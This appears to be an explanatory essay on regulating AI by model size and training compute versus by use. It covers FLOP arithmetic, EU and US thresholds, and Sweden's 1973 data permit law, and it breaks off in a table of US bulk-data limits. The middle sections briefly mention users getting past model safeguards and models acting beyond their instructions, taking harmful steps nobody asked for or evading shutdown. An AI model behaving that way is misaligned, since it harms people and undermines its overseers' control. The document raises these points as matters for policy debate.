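# Regulating AI by model size and compute, or by use: the debate and the comparison with databases and transistors

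## Chollet's claim and the terms needed to test it

On 13 November 2023 François Chollet, a French software engineer and AI researcher then working at Google, wrote a short statement about which parts of artificial intelligence the law should regulate. He thought rules might be needed for the "reckless deployment of certain potentially harmful AI applications" and for monopolistic behaviour by some providers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. However, he wrote, "The technology itself doesn't need regulation anymore than databases or transistors." He compared limits on the size of deep learning models, or on the computation that goes into them, to limits on the size of a database or the number of transistors in a device, and added, "It's pointless and it won't age well." The programmer Simon Willison (2023) posted the statement on his blog the same day,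 with one passage cut.

Two weeks before Chollet made his claim, the White House had issued an order on AI that included a threshold for training computation, and negotiators in Brussels were arguing over whether the EU's AI Act should cover the models underlying applications at all. Three days after Chollet, Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral, whom Willison (2023) also quoted, made much the same argument using a programming language instead of a database. He pointed out that people can write malware in C, and that governments ban the malware but not the language.

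Chollet created Keras, a software library for building neural networks, and now describes himself as co-founder of the AI lab Ndea and of the ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems. *Francois Chollet*, a 2024 profile in TIME, reports his view that more data and more computation will not by themselves produce general intelligence. That view gave him a technical reason to distrust limits on scale, since it implies that they would miss whatever comes next. He devised the puzzles behind the ARC Prize to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the second version of the test rose from 24% to 91% in a year. The results so far don't settle the argument about scale, because the winning programs can run offline, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a product of very large-scale training, reached 100% on the third version with a special test setup.

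### Four claims in one statement

Chollet's few sentences contain four claims, and evidence for one of them may have no bearing on another:

- Harmful applications of AI may need rules, as harmful applications of any software may.
- Monopolistic providers may need rules.
- The technology itself needs none.
- Caps on the size or compute of models are pointless and will age badly.

Chollet hedged his points about applications and monopolies with "may", and people who want to regulate models can accept both. They disagree with him about whether rules on applications and monopolies are enough.

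The claim that the technology needs no regulation is much broader than the claim about caps. If it is right, a government should not even ask a company to report that it is training a very large model. The claim about caps combines the prediction that they will be pointless with the prediction that they will age badly. A pointless cap does no good even on the day it takes effect, but one that ages badly may do some good until ordinary products exceed the statutory limit. So a person could agree with Chollet that caps will age badly and still want one for the next three years.

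The comparison with databases and transistors depends on two premises. The first is that governments do not regulate the size of such things, and old statutes can show whether this is true. The second is that a model's size has as little to do with its dangers as a database's size does. This depends on whether more computation makes models more dangerous, which is mostly an empirical question.

### Parameters, training compute and FLOP

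A trained AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers called parameters, and "model size" means the number of parameters. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then uses the parameters in a series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for each possible next token.

Training sets the values of the model's parameters. A computer runs text through the model, compares its prediction for each next token with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters. Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot introduced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, sixteen times as many, according to Kimi's own announcement.

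Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training a few years ago. Its top speed is 312 trillion FLOP/s, and in a week at that speed it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

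Two totals recur in AI law, 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) and 10^26 FLOP, which is ten times as much. A thousand A100s would need about a year at full speed to reach 10^25. Heim and Koessler estimated that renting newer chips would cost about $7 million for a run of that size and about $70 million for 10^26. They called their rental price optimistic, and the estimates exclude salaries and the experiments before the final run.

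### Estimating a model's training compute

Anyone who knows a language model's size and the amount of text in its training can estimate its training compute with one multiplication:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the factor of six by counting the operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many, so four more. The count leaves out the work of relating the tokens of a passage to one another, because it adds little when the model is large compared with the length of the passage. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 3.15 × 10^23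 FLOP, close to the 3.14 × 10^23 given in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022).

Now take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

And one with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Both match models that Meta released in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's own account, describes a training corpus of about 15 trillion tokens and gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the larger model. The smaller model used a little under two thirds of 10^25 FLOP, which is below both legal thresholds. The larger used almost four times 10^25, still well below 10^26. A threshold of 10^25 therefore separates two models in the same family. On MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, the smaller scores 83.6% and the larger 87.3%.

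Running a finished model takes less compute per token than training it, because it needs only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter. The formula excludes this inference compute, even though a developer can use more of it to get better answers from the same model.

Chollet wrote of size and compute together, but two models of the same size can take very different amounts of compute to train. Many recent models use mixture of experts, a design in which only some of the parameters are used for a given token. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, almost exactly the size of the big Llama, of which 13 billion are active per token. For such models, the formula uses the active count, as *ÜberWeb* (2026) explains in its own estimates. Trinity Large was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which gives about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP,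 roughly a thirtieth of the Llama figure.

| Model | Parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | all | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | all | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | all | about 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
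| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | all | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |

Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has a fiftieth of Trinity Large's parameters but took more compute to train, because Alibaba used so much text. Of the two, a cap of 100 billion parameters would forbid only Trinity Large, and a cap of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP would forbid only Qwen3-8B.

Outsiders can't always calculate a model's training compute. Kimi K3 uses about 104 billion of its parameters on each token, but Moonshot has not published the number of training tokens, according to 华尔街见闻's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an explainer on a Chinese financial news site. By the formula, Kimi K3's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP if Moonshot used more than about 16 trillion tokens. That seems quite likely, because Alibaba used 36 trillion for a far smaller model. Exceeding 10^26 FLOP would take about 160 trillion tokens.

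The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act (2025) let companies choose how to estimate a model's training compute, so long as the estimate is accurate to within 30%. Instead of working from parameters, they may multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' top speed and the share of that speed they reached. An error of 30% would not move either Llama model across a threshold. There is more disagreement about which calculations to include. The Commission wants the total to cover fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after the first large run, and the generation of any private artificial training text. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. Heim and Koessler would count only the first large run. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually added around 1%, and they thought it impractical to make every firm that adjusts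 a model measure its compute again.

In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The Commission's guidelines exclude the larger model's training compute from the smaller model's total. Meta used its 405-billion-parameter Llama model to improve the smaller ones after their main training, so some of the 70-billion-parameter model's abilities probably come from training that would not count toward its total.

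### Caps, thresholds and rules on use

A legislature worried about the larger Llama could write four kinds of rule. People in this debate often switch between them without noticing.

It could set a cap, a limit above which the activity is forbidden. Under a training cap of 10^25 FLOP, Meta could not train the model, even if it would have been harmless.

A compute threshold is also a number of FLOP, but it imposes duties instead of a ban. Meta may still train and release the model, but it takes on duties because the model crosses the threshold. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of this kind at 10^25 FLOP, and the American order of October 2023 set one at 10^26. Heim and Koessler list the EU duties as notifying the Commission, evaluating the model, assessing and reducing the risk of large-scale harm, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure. The European Commission's *General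 FAQ* also describes notification and steps towards safety and security. Thresholds are common in other fields. For example, the EU's Digital Services Act allows a platform with 45 million monthly users in the Union to operate but requires it to assess the risks it poses to society.

The boundary between duties and bans is a little blurred in practice. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models and require them to withdraw a model from the market. A company above the threshold can still have its model banned, but only after a regulator has looked at that model or at the company's conduct. Very heavy duties could also keep a small firm out of the market as surely as a ban.

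A capability threshold is a trigger based on what a model can do in tests, such as whether it can break into a well-defended computer network, regardless of how the developer made it. Such tests are closer to what worries legislators than a count of training operations is, but somebody has to design and run them, and can only do so once there is a model to examine. Heim and Koessler also warn that a developer might shift a model's score on a particular benchmark without much changing what the model can do. By contrast, shrinking a training run to stay under a compute threshold generally makes the model less capable.

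A use rule would regulate an application, such as software that screens job applicants, regardless of the model behind it. The rule would not apply to Meta when it trains or publishes Llama. An employer who builds a screening tool would have to follow the rule whether the tool used Llama, the smaller Llama or a simple statistical formula.

These rules can work together. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, would use them only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. They would then use capability tests to decide what precautions a company must take. They would deal with discrimination in hiring or education largely through rules on those applications, and they think most requirements in AI law should not depend on compute at all. They are cautious because compute is a proxy, an easily measured substitute for something hard to measure. More training compute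 tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to go with greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to bring greater risks. Each of these relationships is loose, and they call the whole chain "very crude".

Their position is therefore closer to Chollet's than the slogans on either side suggest. They disagree with him about whether the technology itself needs any regulation, but perhaps not about caps, since a first filter does not impose one.

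Chollet called caps pointless, but most AI laws that include a compute figure use it as a threshold. His remark therefore does not apply directly to those laws, and a threshold that works well does not refute it. His broader claim that the technology needs no regulation does apply to them, because a duty to report a training run regulates the technology before anyone has put it to use. His prediction about ageing also applies, since any fixed number can become outdated. An outdated threshold burdens firms that have ordinary models with paperwork, or misses dangerous models that took less compute to train, whereas an outdated cap makes ordinary models illegal.

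## The arguments for regulating uses and for regulating development

In May 2023, a witness at a congressional hearing suggested regulating AI by compute or model size. Steven Sinofsky, who once ran Microsoft's Windows division, called this "the most a-technical and short-sighted way to regulate" in *206. On Congressional Hearings On Artificial Intelligence (May 2023)* (Sinofsky, 2023). He asked readers to imagine a fear of "databanks" sweeping the industrialised world in the early 1970s. He pointed out that disk drives in 1980 held 30 megabytes, room for perhaps ten photographs from a modern phone. A limit on database size that seemed generous then would have become absurdly low within a generation.

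Someone could accept this objection to writing a fixed number into law and still want developers to test their models. The wider claim, that law should regulate the uses of the technology rather than the technology itself, needs other arguments. Three well-known AI researchers have made them, though they don't all draw the line between the technology and its uses in the same place.

### The case for regulating uses

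Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, told the news agency AFP that he favoured "regulating a particular application rather than a technology", according to The Star's *Facebook AI guru says regulate its use, not the tech* (2021). He gave a fuller explanation in 2023, when he and the AI researcher Andrew Ng discussed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun objects to regulating research because it produces the knowledge that makes technology safer. He accepts that governments should regulate products that endanger the public, as they do with drugs, cars and aeroplanes, and he counts GPT-4 as a product. His view would therefore allow a government to regulate a general-purpose model once a company offers it to the public, even if nobody has chosen a particular use for it.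 He also thought regulation was premature, and Gizmodo reports that he compared it to regulating jet airlines before anyone had invented them. That argument weakens as models improve.

Ng would regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a 2024 letter against California bill SB 1047, he defines a technology as a tool that people can apply in many ways, and an application as a particular implementation that meets a customer's needs. An electric motor is a technology, while a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb that contains one is an application. The bill might have made the builders of large models liable if somebody used one to cause, for example, $500 million of damage. Ng writes that if the law treated motor makers this way, they would shut down or sell only motors too small for most purposes, and the public would lose blenders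 and dialysis machines as well as guided bombs.

Ng concludes that "safety is a property of applications", an idea he credits to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. For example, nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. According to *How should AI be regulated?*, Narayanan and Kapoor themselves argue that training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't stop determined attackers and gets in the way of legitimate users. In an August 2024 article for Time, Ng praised two measures of the kind he wanted: a Senate bill against non-consensual sexual deepfakes and the Federal Trade Commission's action on fake product reviews.

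Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research and teaching group fast.ai, is more worried about power in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Like Ng, he starts from the generality of the models. Nobody can build a model that works only for good purposes, just as nobody can build such a computer or pen. Developers can therefore comply with a law that demands safe models, he argues, only by keeping the model to themselves and letting the public use it through a restricted service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company still have full access to the model. If AI becomes as powerful as supporters of such laws fear, that access gives a few firms an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments that regulate them. Outsiders will want the same access, and they can steal the parameters, which are only numbers and cost nothing to copy, or spend about $100 million training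 their own model.

Howard would regulate high-risk applications and make the people most responsible for them liable. He would also require disclosure from anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. If a benchtop DNA printer could produce a dangerous pathogen, he would rather secure every such printer than restrict the world's computers. His lab, Answer.AI, later applied the argument to SB 1047. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) argues that the bill as written would cover almost no large models, and that a version that did cover them would block large open-source models entirely.

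The shared argument has four premises:

1. The technology is general. One model serves countless purposes, and its maker can neither foresee nor control most of them.
2. Harm depends on context. The same ability is harmless in one setting and dangerous in another.
3. Existing law covers uses, and legislatures can extend it where it falls short.
4. Limits on development concentrate power in the few firms able to meet them.

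Advocates of regulating use conclude that the law should govern what people do with AI and leave its development alone. Ng argues mostly from AI's generality and the context in which it is used, and Howard from the danger of concentrated power. LeCun shares Howard's fear. According to The Decoder, he thinks the real disaster would be a few corporations taking control of AI.

Others have defended the premise about existing law more fully. a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, points out that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer, and that legislators don't write a separate code for making hammers. Tech Policy Press cites HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which predates the wide use of algorithms in medicine but still protects patients' data when a hospital uses AI.

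Everyday harms depend a good deal on how a model is used. Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, observe that bias and false information occur in models far below any compute threshold, and that a small model in a sensitive job can do more damage than a huge one confined to a laboratory. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) objects that a rule covering every application of a model must leave out the details that make any one of them worrying, and so stays "shallow".

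Regulating AI by use is not always less burdensome than regulating its development. Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* quotes the view that use-based regulation is often far broader in scope. A rule on hiring software may apply to every employer who buys it, while a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP applies to fairly few developers.

### The case for regulating development

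Howard was responding to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), which says that rules for particular sectors are valuable but will probably leave some of the most severe risks uncovered. The paper focuses on frontier models, meaning highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Howard pointed out that several of its authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

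The argument for regulating development begins with abilities nobody expected. A model's overall prediction error falls smoothly as compute grows, but particular abilities, such as answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes appeared suddenly. Proponents of the argument acknowledge a dispute about how real these jumps are. Users also find abilities after release; they discovered, for example, that models solve more problems when told to reason step by step. A regulator who waits for an application to appear may therefore not know which sector to watch.

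Anderljung and colleagues also doubt that developers can reliably prevent misuse, since users keep finding ways around safeguards. Because safeguards may fail, they think somebody should find out what a model can do before the public gets it. Ng cites the same weakness to argue against regulating development, because he thinks it unfair to hold a developer responsible for something no developer can prevent.

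Finally, many more people can misuse a model than can make one. Training one of the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars when this argument was made, but running one costs far less. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access, and within a week users had posted its parameters on several websites. Criminals who obtain a model this way are unlikely to follow rules on its use.

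*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) adds that regulators can't find every deployment, because a single copy of a model runs on relatively little hardware. The setting also doesn't always indicate the danger. Rules on use usually single out sensitive places such as hospitals and courts, but a person could get the design of a new pathogen from a model in an ordinary chat and then share it worldwide. A company's internal use of a model can also be dangerous, before any customer has access.

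This is also a reply to the comparison with hammers. The law can wait for somebody to misuse a hammer because the damage is limited and a court can punish the attacker. Sastry and colleagues would impose controls in advance only for harms too large for anyone to pay for afterwards.

Ng shows that a developer can't guarantee that nobody will misuse a model, but that doesn't rule out making the model safer. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, points out that developers can change the training data or teach a model to refuse harmful requests, which their customers can't do. It also replies to Ng that regulating a product at several stages is normal. A drug company has to show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, and a doctor still has to prescribe it properly. Aircraft makers, airlines and pilots each have their own duties. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance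 in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) adds that training establishes a model's abilities, that every system built on the model inherits them, and that no single application reveals them all.

None of this requires a cap on model size. Anderljung and colleagues propose safety standards, registration and reporting, and a means of enforcement, possibly licences. A licence is the closest of these to a cap, because it forbids an activity until an official approves it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) defends a system, modelled partly on aircraft certification, that would require approval to train a model, to release its parameters and to give customers access. Howard's premise about concentration is strongest against licensing, because an official would decide who may compete with the existing firms. It is much weaker against a duty to report a training run, which would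 exclude hardly anyone.

### Compute as a point of control, and the comparison with uranium

Regulating development requires something to measure and, for stronger rules, something to control. Sastry and colleagues prefer compute to the other inputs to AI (data, algorithms and talent) because of four properties.

Compute is detectable, because a large training run often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. One estimate put the number of data centres with a capacity above 100 megawatts, the class used to train GPT-4, at only about 140 in 2023. Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and two users can't have the same computing time. Ideas are much harder to contain, as the American government found when it failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Compute is quantifiable, because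 inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. The supply is also concentrated. One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and it depends on ASML, the only producer of the machines that print the finest circuits. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips when the paper appeared.

These properties show that governments could control large-scale compute, but not that compute is a good measure of danger. Heim and Koessler, who would use it only as a first filter, call its link with a model's abilities and risks its most important feature, though perhaps also the most disputed. Compute can also be estimated before a training run begins, which lets a developer take precautions, such as protection against theft, while the model is still in training. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Heim and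 Koessler also propose that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and more provisional the duty attached to it should be. On this principle, compute can justify requiring a notification or a safety test, but it is a poor basis for a ban.

A filter also matters for the premise about concentration. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, argues that regulators who dropped compute and judged models only by their dangerous abilities would have to demand expensive tests of every new model, which many start-ups could not afford. A rising threshold would limit the tests to a handful of large developers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) goes further and proposes placing duties on the large developers themselves instead of on particular models or uses.

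Sastry and colleagues also compare compute with uranium. Miners dig up uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into fuel or, with further enrichment, material for a bomb. In AI, factories make chips, and developers use the chips to train models that may fall above or below some level of ability. Both processes are long, expensive and open to monitoring. Inspectors keep accounts of nuclear material from the mine to its disposal, and governments could keep similar accounts of chips. Chips would be easier to account for in one respect, because some steps in chipmaking have only one manufacturer, while each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59.

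The paper acknowledges that the comparison between chips and uranium has limits. Chips give off no radiation that a border guard could detect. A chip is also less like uranium than like the centrifuge that enriches it, because the chip processes data as a centrifuge processes uranium. Enriched uranium has a narrow range of uses, while a capable model has a great many, so the uranium comparison omits the variety of uses that Ng's motor comparison emphasises.

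The most serious difference between compute and uranium arises after training. Someone who learns how a nuclear weapon works still needs the enriched material, but someone who downloads a finished model gets the result of all that compute without owning the chips used to train it. The comparison is therefore a reasonable guide to control before a model's release but a poor one afterwards. It also becomes less accurate over time, because the compute needed for a given AI ability falls as methods improve, while physics more or less fixes how much enriched uranium a bomb of a given design needs. Sastry and colleagues accept that improving methods will erode controls on compute, and recommend reviewing any threshold at least once a year.

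### Where the comparisons hold and where they fail

Chollet's database and transistor, Ng's motor and a trained model are all general-purpose tools. They differ in other ways that matter to the argument for use rules:

| | Can one unit do serious harm? | Can it act beyond a user's instructions? | Can others copy it? | Can its maker recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor | No | No | Only with a chip factory | In principle, with the device around it |
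| Database | Yes, if it holds sensitive data | No | Yes | Not after a leak |
| Electric motor | Rarely, and only nearby | No | Only with a factory | Yes |
| Trained model | Depends on its abilities | Yes, if it has tools and chooses its own steps | Yes, with its parameters | Only while the parameters stay private |

The premise that harm depends on context is weaker when a single unit can do a lot of harm. The motor in a guided bomb only supplies rotation. The bomb maker could have bought it from almost anyone, and still has to find the explosive and the guidance system elsewhere. A model that gave an amateur a workable pathogen design would supply the part that is hard to get, so an inspector could learn something important by testing the model without knowing how it would be used.

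Whether a model can do this has to be tested, and the answer changes over time. *From Turing to Tomorrow* reports studies in which models at the level of GPT-4 slightly improved a layperson's ability to carry out a biological attack but did not help experts. OpenAI later rated its o1 and o3 models as a medium risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and those models are already old. But Ng's comparison works well for biased hiring, because the harm arises when an employer relies on the software to choose between applicants, and a test of the underlying model may reveal little about that harm.

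Some regulation applies to the technology itself even in the everyday comparisons. The EU sets minimum efficiency standards for electric motors according to their power, whatever machine they go into, though the aim is to save energy, not to prevent misuse. Frazier and Reddie compare a Ford F-150 pickup truck, which careful drivers take through a city at 10 miles per hour, with a small Fiat that inexperienced teenagers drive at 90. The Fiat is obviously more dangerous, but American law also requires a commercial licence to drive the heaviest trucks, so it uses weight as a threshold alongside its rules on driving. Frazier and Reddie themselves would let a model's compute trigger a closer look at its data and intended use.

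A model's ability to act beyond its instructions complicates the premise about existing law. Howard argues that a model only turns some numbers into others and can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it, so developing one can't be a harmful activity. This is true if "use" includes any time the model runs. But developers run their models constantly during training and testing, sometimes with access to other software. If a model does damage during a test, that use happened in the laboratory, so a law on uses would have to apply there too. Ordinary liability also depends on identifying a person who did something wrong, which is harder when a model takes a harmful step nobody asked for than when someone misuses a hammer.

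Howard thinks controls on models are futile because people can copy them, while Anderljung and colleagues want checks before release. These positions partly concern different stages, since copying defeats control only after the parameters have been released or leaked. But Howard also expects volunteers to pool their gaming computers to train large models, as they lent processing time to the scientific projects Folding@home and SETI@home. If he is right, a cap on training or a duty to report would be hard to enforce. Sastry and colleagues doubt that scattered consumer devices would suit the most powerful models, because the chips that train them need very fast connections to one another.

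The database is also a closer comparison than the transistor because it is easy to copy. Anyone with access can copy a database of medical records, and its owner can't take it back after a leak. But the example is awkward for Chollet, because Sweden began requiring permits for computerised registers of personal data in 1973.

Ng made an exception to his rule for research whose results can't be reversed. In his conversation with LeCun, he approved of the precautions that biologists adopted at the 1975 Asilomar conference for experiments on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. He said a new pathogen might escape, and no government could switch it off. He thought AI was different because governments can order companies to shut down their servers, and because he considered it implausible for decades that an AI could outwit everyone trying to stop it. Shutting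 down servers would stop a model that runs only on its developer's machines, but not one that thousands of people have downloaded, and those open models are the ones Ng most wants to protect. If an open model could help its users cause harm on the scale of an epidemic, his reason for accepting containment in biology would apply to it too, and the precautions would have to come before its release.

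## Databases: Sweden's permit law of 1973 and America's bulk data limits of 2025

The fear of databanks that Sinofsky imagined was real in Sweden, where it led to the world's first national data protection law in 1973. Chollet's comparison assumes that governments do not regulate databases, so the Swedish law is an obvious test of it.

### The census of 1970

Every Swedish resident had a personal number, which made it easy to match records across computer files. A principle dating from 1766 also gave citizens access to most official records, and companies could buy personal data that the authorities had collected for other purposes. *When Computers Became Dangerous* (Ilshammar, 2007) describes how these practices became the subject of a national argument in October 1970, when households had to return their census forms. The questions differed little from those of 1960 and 1965, but this time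 newspapers attacked Statistics Sweden, the office that ran the census and sold some of the data it held. Critics feared that officials could combine ordinary details from many files into an intimate picture of a person. They also disliked that landlords collected the forms and could read them.

It's unclear how much the public shared these fears. In a survey that autumn, 71% of respondents thought the census had been useful and only 13% had felt uneasy about giving some of the details, though 35% saw a risk that the data would leak. Statistics Sweden ran the survey while it was being criticized, so the results may be slightly biased in its favor.

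Some critics wanted to ban computerised registers or personal numbers altogether. Parliament never went that far, but in the spring of 1972 it refused to fund a planned central population register until the country had a data protection law, even though existing systems already held all the data. This pause on building one database was the closest Sweden came to a cap. Parliament passed the Data Act in April 1973 with very little disagreement. The West German state of Hesse had passed a data law in 1970, but it covered only the state's own records.

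### A permit for each register

The Data Act required anyone who wanted to keep a computerised register of personal data to first get a permit from a new agency, the Data Inspection Board. A register meant any file, list or other notes kept by automatic data processing and containing information about identifiable people. The act did not cover a list of customers on paper cards, but a firm needed a permit to put the same list on a computer. In that sense Sweden regulated the technology itself, but only where it held information about people, so a computerised inventory of spare parts needed no permit.

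*The Data Act 1973* (1996), the Swedish Data Inspection Board's translation of the act as amended to 1989, sets out how the Board decided whether to permit a register. The Board had to grant permission unless it had reason to expect "undue encroachment" on the privacy of the people in the register. It considered the nature and quantity of the data, where the data came from, and what those people were likely to think of the register. The act set no numerical threshold for the quantity of data, so officials weighed it case by case.

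When the Board approved a register, it fixed the register's purpose. It could add conditions on the register's contents, equipment and processing, and on who could receive the data, how long the keeper could store them and how to keep them secure. Its inspectors could enter any premises where a computer processed data. Anyone who kept a register without the necessary permission risked a fine or up to a year in prison, and would normally forfeit the register.

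These conditions were mostly about use. The act therefore regulated both the technology and its applications, the two sides of the debate. Keeping a register on a computer required a permit, and the permit tied the register to a stated application.

### What happened as computers spread

In its 1973 bill, the government estimated that Sweden had about 4,000 computerised registers of personal data and expected some 500 more a year. At that rate, there would have been about 7,000 by 1979. *User Needs and Confidentiality in Sweden* (von Brunken, 1979) reports that the Board had received about 20,000 applications by the spring of that year. The forecast was clearly far too low, even though applications and registers are not quite the same thing.

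The Board had handled 18,000 of the applications, 65% of them by a simplified procedure. The rest, which included research files, often took a lot of work. The Board charged 315 kronor an hour, though researchers sometimes paid less. Carl-Gunnar Janson, a sociologist and dean at Stockholm University, argued that files used purely for research should need no licence, because they were different from the files officials used to make decisions about people. He said the act had already harmed research, and he expected the bureaucracy to reduce research further. Government amendments that took effect in July 1979 instead extended the licence requirement to the collection of data for later processing by computer.

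Parliament began to relax the system in 1982. CIPIL, a law research centre at Cambridge, notes that an amendment that year exempted files from the permit requirement if individuals set them up themselves or people kept them only for personal use. The act later required most other keepers of registers to notify the Board, which gave them a licence number. The Board did not examine the substance of the notification, and one licence covered any number of registers. Keepers still needed full permission for sensitive data, judgements about people, data on people with no tie to them (such as membership, employment or custom), and data taken from other registers. Even these categories gained exemptions. Doctors could record their patients' illnesses without permission, employers could record sick leave, and churches and parties could record the beliefs that made people members.

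The exemptions were a sensible way to keep the permit system's workload manageable, because they let the Board stop examining ordinary registers and concentrate on those that seemed most likely to do harm. But they could not fix the definition of a register, which came from a time when a computer file was a set of similar records with one purpose.

Jacob Palme, a Swedish computer scientist, ran one of the country's first electronic bulletin boards, where users could write messages to each other on any subject. Palme (1998) recounts in *Swedish Attempts to Regulate the Internet* that the 1973 act required a description of the information in each database, but nobody could describe in advance what users would write, so the authorities forbade the board in 1978. They allowed it a year later on condition that nobody discussed politics or religion, because the act restricted the storage of people's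 political and religious opinions. The operator also had to erase personal messages after a month and public ones after two years. The users ignored the rules, and Palme kept a tape of the public discussions.

The same problem returned on a much larger scale with the internet, where ordinary text is full of people's names. Palme argues that the act made almost all use of the internet in Sweden illegal. He campaigned against the act, and his commentary on its clauses, *The Swedish Data Act is in conflict with freedom of speech*, openly mocks it. Still, "any file, list or other notes" about identifiable people does seem to cover most emails and web pages. When the government put its first database online in the early 1990s, someone pointed out that it broke the act, and the government quickly made an exception for itself. In 1998 the head of the Board said that it would prosecute only abuse.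 The act did not define abuse, so in practice the Board decided whether a web page was legal.

### The replacement of 1998

In a January 1995 report, the Data Inspection Board's own inquiry recommended replacing the act with a more general privacy law that did not depend on any technology. The government agreed that summer. In its instructions to a drafting committee, reprinted in *Integritet offentlighet informationsteknik* (Regeringen, 1997), it called the act obsolete in both content and legal design and told the committee to assume that the new law would be independent of technology. In the bill that followed, the government remarked that nobody had come forward to defend the old act. Sweden also needed a new law because it had joined the European Union and had to put the Union's 1995 data protection directive into national law.

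The new law, *Personal Data Act (1998:204)* (1998), replaced the register with the "processing" of personal data as its basic unit. It defined processing as any operation on such data, automatic or not, including collecting, storing, altering and retrieving them. People no longer needed to ask whether a web page or an email counted as a register.

Palme reports that the conservative and liberal parties wanted a law that listed the harmful uses of personal information and left other uses unregulated, which would have been regulation by use in Chollet's sense. The majority rejected the proposal, arguing that the EU directive required a general law. In some respects the new act reached further than the old one, since it also covered some paper files.

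The permit for each register and the old definition of a register became outdated, but much of the rest survived. The Board remained the supervisor and still exists under another name. People who hold personal data must still keep them for a stated purpose, and individuals can still ask to see what an organisation holds about them. Prior review also survived in a narrow form, because the government could require three weeks' notice of processing that carried particular risks to privacy. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation replaced the Swedish act in 2018 and kept the same broad approach.

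### American limits on transfers of bulk data

Unlike the two Swedish laws, a recent American rule contains a numerical size limit. The rule took effect on 8 April 2025 and is meant to stop six "countries of concern" (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela) from obtaining large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. The Department of Justice's official summary, *Data Security*, calls the controls "effectively export controls". They also apply to transactions with "covered persons", such as companies based in one of these countries or half owned by its government.

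The rule begins to apply at a different number for each kind of data, as Columbia University's *DOJ Data Security Program* sets out for its researchers:

| Kind of data | Rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Other molecular data, such as proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial data | 10,000 people |
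| Ordinary identifiers, such as linked passport and Social Security numbers | 100,000 people |

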